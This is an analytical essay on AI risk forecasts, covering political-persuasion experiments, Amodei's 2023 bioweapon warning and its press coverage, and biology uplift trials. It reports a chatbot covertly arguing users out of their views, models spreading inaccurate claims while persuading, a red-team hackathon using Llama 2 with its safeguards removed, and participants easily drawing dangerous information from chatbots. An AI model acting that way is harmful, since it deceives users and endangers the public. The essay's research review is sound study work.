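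*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports one of these experiments, run during the 2024 campaign, in which about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for television ads. The pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters about a point and a half towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to ten points. So the ability Altman described already existed in 2024, although no investigator has found a campaign that used it on a scale that mattered.

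*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 different models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which both Hawley and the World Economic Forum had feared, made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, so a voter could be misinformed without seeing a deepfake.

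The models have kept improving. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is harder to dismiss than a shift on a questionnaire because the donors gave up actual money.

A campaign would still have to get voters to talk to the chatbot. The participants in these studies had agreed to take part, but most voters do not want to debate a political chatbot. If a campaign had persuaded one voter in 100 to have such a conversation, and 2% of those voters had switched sides, it would have changed 0.02% of the vote, about a twentieth of the shift needed to reverse the result in Wisconsin. The point that Simon, Altay and Mercier made in 2023 about the distribution of fakes applies to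 these conversations too.

A company or government could get around this problem by building the persuasion into a chatbot that people already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested this in *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinion by 21 points.

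That result is directly relevant to the "last human election" forecast but can't rule it out, because Raskin imagined bots that would befriend voters and influence them for years, and the experiment lasted only two months and concerned one policy. More than two of Raskin's six years remain, and they include the next presidential election. The forecast is still undetermined, but it relies on slow, hidden persuasion, the kind that has worked least well so far.

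## Dated and conditional warnings about AI-assisted biological attack

Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate on 25 July 2023 is easier to judge than most of the election forecasts because it had a time frame, a condition and a fairly definite event. The event was AI systems becoming able to supply the knowledge needed for a biological attack. Amodei did not forecast an attack, although several news organisations reported the warning as if he had, and some of what he said aloud that day made the mistake easy.

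### What Amodei wrote

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present, and loss of control over very capable systems was further off. He asked the senators to concentrate on the risks in between, which they would face in "two to three years", especially the misuse of biology.

Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity experts. Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that they would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces" if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were not put in place.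 This could give many more people the "technical capability" to carry out a large-scale attack.

The event is therefore something AI systems can do, whether or not anybody uses them to do it. The horizon runs from July 2025 to July 2026. The probability is the vaguest part, since "substantial" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. The warning applies only if adequate guardrails are absent, and people could easily disagree about which guardrails are "appropriate". Amodei ran a company that sold AI and had taken about $300 million from Google. He also wanted the government to test every new model, which a rich laboratory can afford more easily than a small one. But he conceded that strict tests might substantially slow AI development, including his own company's.

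Amodei explained part of his extrapolation. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He multiplied these together to get a rough measure of a system's power, which gives annual growth of between

2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times,

or between 32 and 8,000 times over two to three years. That is a good reason to expect better models. It does not tell anyone how much more power a model needs before it can guide a novice through every difficult step, and Anthropic did not publish the results from which Amodei was extrapolating. He offered the senators a private briefing instead.

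### What he said aloud

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei left the condition out of his opening statement. After mentioning the missing pieces, he went straight to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He also dropped the phrase "technical capability", which made the sentence sound more like a forecast of attacks, although strictly it was still about what people would be able to do.

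Later in the hearing, according to the transcript published by Hendrix, Amodei referred to biological risks "likely to come in two to three years". He included the condition again near the end, when Senator Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do.

| Version | Event | Period | Strength | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | AI can fill in all the missing steps | 2 to 3 years | "substantial risk" | No adequate guardrails |
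| Opening statement | The same, "enabling" more people to attack | 2 to 3 years | "substantial risk" | None |
| Answer to Senator Blumenthal | Biological risks from AI models arrive | 2 to 3 years | "likely" | None |
| Answer to Senator Hawley | "a really bad time" | 2025, 2026, perhaps 2024 | Not stated | Nothing restrains what people can do with AI |

When Amodei cut his long written statement down to a few minutes, he kept the alarming part and left out the condition. It would be unfair to say that he had withdrawn the condition, because the senators had it in writing and heard it again before they left. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, had already shortened the warning before Amodei spoke. He told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that it might be less. Neither Bengio nor Russell gave a date for biological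 attacks in his opening statement.

### How reporters retold it

The phrase "in as little as two years", which the Press Herald printed, also appears in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. The phrase is the reporter's and is not in Amodei's written testimony or opening statement. It drops the third year and changes the claim from what an AI system can do to what people could use it to create. The same article said that Amodei had "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons. It quoted his remark about having a bad time without restraints on AI, but not in connection with bioweapons, so a reader would not have known that the two were linked.

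The Washington Times (2023) went further and reported a warning that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", with no probability or condition and only a vague date. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) suggests weapons that run on AI, which Amodei was not discussing. Bartz's Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, left out the "substantial risk" and the two to three years, but was more careful on one point, making clear that AI could not yet help anyone build a biological weapon. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) was very similar, but its headline linked this risk to human extinction, which Amodei had treated separately, and the article wrongly called him a senator.

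Fox News covered the warning best. It reported that AI might soon give bad actors the "capacity" for biological attacks, and it quoted the central sentence of Amodei's opening statement in full. It did not mention the condition, but Amodei had not mentioned it in that statement either.

A critic who says Amodei predicted AI-made bioweapons by July 2025 is repeating a newspaper summary that misdescribes his warning. Amodei is partly to blame, because his spoken version was easier to misreport than his written one. Other journalists were writing in the same style independently of Amodei. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* cites a warning in Vox that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy".

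### Other warnings of 2023 and 2024

Few of the other biological warnings from these years had a date. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three small groups of people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several viruses and pointed to published research on them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents.

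That forecast is bold and made without a "may", but it depends on a discovery rather than a date. Soice and colleagues thought that none of the viruses the chatbots had named was a likely source of a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly cause one if released, but people without scientific training could not obtain it, and the other viruses might not spread well enough. They also wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" lead a novice reliably to a new pandemic. Their forecast is undetermined and could remain so until somebody identifies a suitable agent. They also advised having outside experts evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3, which dated from 2020. Many harmless models would have needed this test, just as many would have fallen under the limits on training computation that other groups proposed in 2023, though a test is a much lighter burden than a licence.

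That October, Gopal and colleagues (2023) reported on a hackathon in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Participants questioned Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 while openly pretending to have malicious aims. A version whose safeguards the researchers had removed helped the participants plan how to obtain a dangerous virus, though they did not find every step they needed. The paper's warning was about future models and had no date. Gopal and colleagues wanted a law making developers liable for any misuse of a released model that caused damage above a set amount.

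The British government's warnings were fairly guarded in the weeks around its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said in a speech the week before the summit that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons if governments got it wrong. One government paper, which covered the risks of generative AI up to 2025, said AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about such weapons, but that materials, equipment and practical skill would remain obstacles, though shrinking ones. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the summit named biotechnology as an area of particular concern but gave no date.

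Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, was less restrained that month, speaking of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", as quoted in Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Her phrase seems to describe AI designing the weapon, rather than just filling in steps for a person. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee the same month, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby asked for two precautions: a rapid assessment of whether existing policy would deal with the worst biological risks, and compulsory testing of the relevant models.

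Some official statements in 2024 were less alarming. In January, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not, at the time, significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*). Later that year, OpenAI reported that its o1 model could help experts with some of the planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still rated the risk as limited, because non-experts would need laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

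### The sceptics' case

The most thorough early criticism was the essay *Propaganda or Science*, from about November 2023. Its pseudonymous author, 1a3orn, followed up every citation about biological risk in a GovAI policy paper on open-weight models and applied two tests. The first was whether a model provides information that people could not easily get elsewhere, since otherwise it adds no danger. The second was whether a lack of that information is what stops people from making a weapon. The physics of atomic bombs is in textbooks, for example, but refined uranium is hard to obtain, so governments control the uranium instead of censoring the textbooks.

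The MIT exercise had no similar group looking for the same things with a search engine, so there is no way to tell what the chatbots added. 1a3orn found that most of the alarming material was easy to locate online. Policy papers had repeatedly cited the exercise as evidence that AI increased the danger, but Soice and colleagues claimed less than many who cited them, describing their work as "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The Llama 2 hackathon also lacked a group with only a search engine.

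1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, which at least compared its models with the right baseline, internet access alone. In a 2023 blog post, Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company believed that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work "relative to solely having internet access". It called the effect "likely small today" but worried that the risk could become real within two to three years. Anthropic did not publish the data, so readers could not tell how small the effect was or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet.

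1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations in this chain of citations, and suggested that it had either overlooked the missing control groups or paid for footnotes to support a policy it already favoured. In reply, someone who had worked for 18 months at an organisation funded by the foundation could recall only one case of the foundation asking for specific work, a project of case studies on standards. The foundation's motives matter less than the design of the studies, because an experiment without a control group is weak regardless of who funds it.

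Peppin and colleagues, including Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the count of election deepfakes, made a broader case a year later. They described an attack as a chain that runs from an intention and an idea through laboratory work and testing to release. A chatbot's information helps mainly near the beginning. Later steps require equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. By then two studies had compared people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone, and had found no statistically significant uplift (improvement in performance from AI help).

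Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One source was 2022 Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, who later helped to write the MIT paper and was clearly still worried despite that number. They also examined specialised AI tools that predict or design biological molecules, and judged that these were too unreliable outside narrow tasks, and had too little data, to be much of a danger yet. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models, so people on this side of the argument had commercial interests too.

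### The replies

Defenders first answered that the sceptics were attacking a claim about existing models, when the warnings concerned future ones. Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* quoted a footnote in the GovAI paper stating that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. One commenter wrote that nobody serious was claiming this. That was slightly overstated, since Jeffrey Ladish had wanted the government to stop the release of Llama 2. But it was true of Amodei, who told the senators that the open models released so far posed "relatively limited" risks.

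1a3orn replied that the papers made factual claims about models that might be far in the future, but recommended starting policies now. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the policies are justified. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so any precaution has to come before the danger is certain.

A researcher on the Llama 2 study conceded that comparing the model with a search engine would have made the study more rigorous, and that its results did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk. But the researcher argued that people value language models as cheap tutors as well as stores of facts, and asked whether the sceptics would bet that such models would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. If they would not, the researcher said, they needed to explain why weapons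 research should be different.

This is the best argument on the defenders' side, because the two kinds of research use many of the same skills. It is a reason to expect AI to help eventually, but it gives little indication of whether that will happen in two years or ten, and none of how much the help would do for an amateur. Another commenter, who favoured open models, accepted that AI would be useful to weapon makers but noted that electric light and paper are too, and wanted evidence that AI helped with bioweapons more than with everything else. Someone else suggested asking whether AI would help attackers more than it helped the people defending against them, which is a better comparison.

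The two sides also disagreed about practical skill. Defenders pointed out that laboratory beginners constantly ask senior colleagues for advice, and that a chatbot could answer many of the same questions. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology doubted that this would help many people, because anyone able to follow such complicated instructions could probably have learned the subject some other way.

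In an invented example, 20% of would-be attackers can acquire the knowledge they need and 1% of those can then do the laboratory work, so 0.2% succeed overall. If AI raised the first figure to 80%, the overall rate would rise to 0.8%. Sceptics stress how low that rate remains, while defenders stress that it has quadrupled. If AI coaching also raised the success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 5%, the overall rate would be 4%, or 20 times the original. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far advice can make up for a lack of practice, which researchers can learn only by testing novices in a real laboratory.

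A commenter from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where some of the MIT paper's authors worked, added that researchers in the field often rely on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, but admitted that someone who had misunderstood a secret example would still be wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence must be above reproach, and should invite its critics to examine its work and pay them for their time. That is a reasonable standard, and Anthropic did not meet it in 2023. Amodei testified that the officials his company had briefed "found the results disquieting", which does not show that they had checked them.

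### What the deadline tests

The period from July 2025 to July 2026 could test three different claims, which people often run together.

The written testimony is about capability, so to check it, researchers have to find out whether a model without guardrails can supply the missing knowledge. They can't learn this from the number of attacks.

A second claim would be that malicious people can get this help. That depends on Amodei's condition, which has been only partly met. Companies have added safeguards to their own models, but Congress had still not made testing compulsory by June 2026, when Amodei was again asking for it and calling for "more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). One company's safeguards also do not stop someone from using an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. If ordinary users cannot get dangerous help from a well-guarded chatbot, that alone does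 not show that the 2023 warning was wrong.

Even people who are very worried about AI-assisted biological attacks expect few of them, though most critics test the warning by looking for attacks. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. Its author guesses that releasing them would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year and kill about 100,000 people a year on average. If the increase were exactly 0.1% a year, there would be a 99.7% chance of no such pandemic in three years, so not seeing one would tell us almost nothing about whether the estimate was right. The author calls the figure quite uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

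Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats converting capability test results into risk estimates as a separate task. Such an estimate depends partly on who would benefit from the AI system's help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the typical American mass shooter acts alone and has no particular expertise or resources. An AI system that helped only trained biologists would do little for someone like that.

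The absence of attacks counts against the boldest claims. If chatbots had made bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" in 2023, someone would probably have tried it, unless hardly anyone wants to. One sceptic in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay suspected that few people want to, and bet that people still would not do it when smarter models arrived.

### The record of incidents

Peppin and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no case of someone causing real harm by misusing a specialised AI tool for biology. Their statement did not cover ordinary chatbots or failed plots. When the shorter of Amodei's two periods ended in July 2025, no AI-assisted biological attack was publicly known.

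Biological attacks were rare before chatbots. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, failed to produce an effective biological weapon even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. One of the papers that 1a3orn reviewed suggested that a chatbot might have corrected a basic misunderstanding he had, but left open whether it would have taught him more than a search engine. Because attempts are so rare, AI could make success several times more likely and most years would still pass without an attack.

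A documented plot would also be hard to interpret. If police found questions about pathogens in a suspect's chatbot history, they would know that the suspect had asked for help, but not whether the answers were useful or whether a library would have done as well. Investigators might also never learn that an attacker had used AI. After an outbreak, they might not even agree that anyone had caused it, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests. The most informative case would be one in which an untrained person got much further than earlier amateurs and left records of what the AI had contributed.

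## What trials of AI help in biology have measured

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a difficult but harmless biology task, let only some of them use AI, and measure how much better those people do. Trials of mid-2025 models suggest that AI helped novices a great deal with written questions but only slightly, if at all, in a real laboratory. The laboratory effect was smaller than most experts had predicted. Companies have since replaced those models several times.

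### How an uplift trial works

The researchers first randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a comparison group without it. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all pick the AI group, and their success would reflect their motivation as much as the AI. The comparison group can use the internet, because an attacker without a chatbot would still have Google, YouTube and published papers. The MIT classroom exercise of 2023 had no comparison group.

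The researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results. A trial produces many measurements, and some may favour AI by luck. If AI had no effect and a researcher checked 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A researcher who has publicly registered the main outcome beforehand can't present that lucky measure as the main result. It also helps if the graders don't know whose work they are grading.

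Most trials ask for written work, such as answers to questions or a plan that experts mark. This is quick and safe, but a plan that impresses a grader may fail in the laboratory. Written trials also leave out the manual work, where sceptics expect most amateurs to fail, while laboratory trials include it. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the largest laboratory trial, wrote for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that it cost $1.9 million. Some written tests have cost more. Righetti thought that people able to run such a trial were harder to find than the money, as this one had occupied a team of four for over a year.

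### The first trials

The two studies that Peppin and colleagues relied on in 2024 both used written tasks. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 36 people with different levels of expertise planned fictional attacks, some with the internet alone and others with one of two chatbots as well. Plans made with one chatbot scored slightly lower than those made without AI and plans made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbots were public versions that often refused to help, so the study partly measured their safeguards.

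OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, avoided that problem by giving experts a research version of GPT-4. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, about half of each group with the model and half without. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each of the four groups, only a large one would have been. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they are almost three years old and tested even older models.

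Few companies followed with trials of their own. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a controlled trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic (it evidently did not count OpenAI's older study). In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that, after this and other tests, the company could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help, which would have been hard to rule out with groups that small.

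### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

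Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff trained them in safety but taught them no techniques, and they had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices and network.

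The five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

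The results for single tasks were slightly better for AI. These are the rounded success rates from the plain-language summary that Active Site published.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

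The difference in cell culture was close to statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but that was one of many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17.

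The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. The 1.42 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished. It applies to a typical task, though people sometimes misreport it as a 1.42-fold rise in the number who completed the whole sequence.

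Participants both with and without AI rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI most did no better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

### Why the trial cannot exclude a moderate effect

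There were only nine completions, so a few people could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished and two fewer in the other, the count would have been six to three, and the headline would have been that AI doubled novices' success. The 95% interval around the actual result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

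Hong and colleagues had assumed that many more people would finish, 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31). At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

The summary "no significant difference" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean "no difference", but the trial did rule out very large effects. If the models of mid-2025 had made novices five or ten times as likely to finish, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it. The result gave anyone who believed in 2025 that a chatbot could turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist over a summer good reason to change their mind.

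The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take a year, and they couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home.

### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 77 people to predict the result. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with what happened. The table shows the median forecast of how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

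| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed, and all expected AI to help. Chance can't explain an error this large, because four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, below even the superforecasters' 16%.

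These are the clearest failed forecasts in the dispute over AI and biology, because the forecasters gave numbers for a definite event and learned the outcome within months. They count against the biosecurity experts, who are close to the people critics have in mind. But the superforecasters, who had no professional reason to exaggerate, made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

The median forecaster expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27 divided by 12), and the trial was too small to rule that out. The virologists were the furthest off on how many novices would finish, but their median forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.33, close to the modest gain that Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled data. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard their own work is for a beginner more than how much a chatbot helps.

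Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A small change is reasonable, because the trial measured only one of the obstacles a novice would face in causing an outbreak.

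The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They did not expect such a result soon. They predicted a 7% success rate with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their earlier forecast was too high, and they may have overcorrected by making these too low.

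### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came out in the same month as the Active Site paper and appeared to find the opposite. It reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation. Their participants also used models from about the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

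Participants did all the work at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI on some tasks and not on others. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer design and coding problems, usually one each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. On three of the four question sets with expert scores available, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it.

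The gain is smaller than the 4.16 multiplier suggests, because accuracy started very low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the paper, points out that average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those averages is roughly 3.4, so the 4.16 must come from a more elaborate calculation. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

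AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices overruled good answers or failed to ask for them. Because the models do so well alone, a person can score well on a written test by copying their answers, and the trial then measures mainly the model's ability. Copying is not enough in work with living cells, where the person has to carry out the procedure. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two trials. The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the same models could produce both a fourfold gain on written questions and a 1.4-fold gain at the bench.

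Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used dangerously from the models, even with the models' normal safeguards in place. Someone who wanted such information in 2025 could evidently get some of it from a commercial chatbot.

### Bad advice and better models

Sceptics took the Active Site result as confirmation that a lack of practical skill stops amateurs. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the cloning task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that requires no manual skill.

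In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used those instead. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose last attempt could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so manual skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the original rate suggested. The models had often given bad advice about which materials to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

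This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it is not evidence of how much they would help a novice. The people who chose correctly may have been the most capable, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% with the right materials. The internet group faced the same choice without AI and succeeded slightly more often. SecureBio has argued elsewhere that the barrier of practical skill is a myth, so it had a view to defend. Repeating the trial would settle the matter far better than rereading old transcripts.

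Trials like this are out of date almost as soon as they finish. Righetti counted four new leading models released during the Active Site trial, and wanted researchers to run such trials about twice a year. The models that participants used in 2025 often got genetic sequences wrong. Since the last session in August 2025, Anthropic alone has announced at least eight more Claude models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newest of them wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

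Progress in biology has been less even. Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025, before the laboratory trial began. So a high score on this test doesn't guarantee much help in the laboratory. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% that September on a slightly revised version.

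Newer tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents what experiment to do next. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older set of questions that Zhang and colleagues used.) The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint they often showed that they had the knowledge, but a novice could not supply that hint. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because the tidy charts and pictures in earlier tests may hide how ambiguous real results are.

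### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

Anthropic ran a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. It described the trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on abilities and risks that it published with the model in April 2026. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, and a mistake at any one of them would make the procedure fail.

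The 12 people who used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 fatal mistakes in their protocols, while ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than those of the comparison group, which was only six people using the internet alone. The best protocols still contained two fatal mistakes, so none would have worked.

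Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes per protocol as notable. At an average of 1.8, most protocols would still be useless. If each of the 18 points independently had a 90% chance of being right, only about 15% of protocols (0.9^18) would have no fatal mistake. At an average of 4.3 mistakes, the figure is below 1%. These percentages are rough because real mistakes tend to occur together, but they show why a large improvement in the average score can produce hardly any usable protocols.

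The trial is the closest thing to a direct test of Amodei's 2023 warning that AI might soon supply "all the missing pieces". AI had still not supplied them all, even to people with doctorates, three months before the end of the longer of the two periods he gave. However, the trial was small, and comparisons between models are unreliable. In an earlier trial, users of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than users of its successor, perhaps because they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. The Opus 4.5 users scored about twice as high as a comparison group of 11.

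The biologists may have contributed little to the protocols they wrote with Mythos Preview's help. The model also wrote five protocols alone, and these averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern among novices.

Anthropic's later exercises are harder to interpret as uplift trials. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 by asking five small teams to devise a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants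 judged the task impossible without the model, but there was no comparison group to test their opinion.

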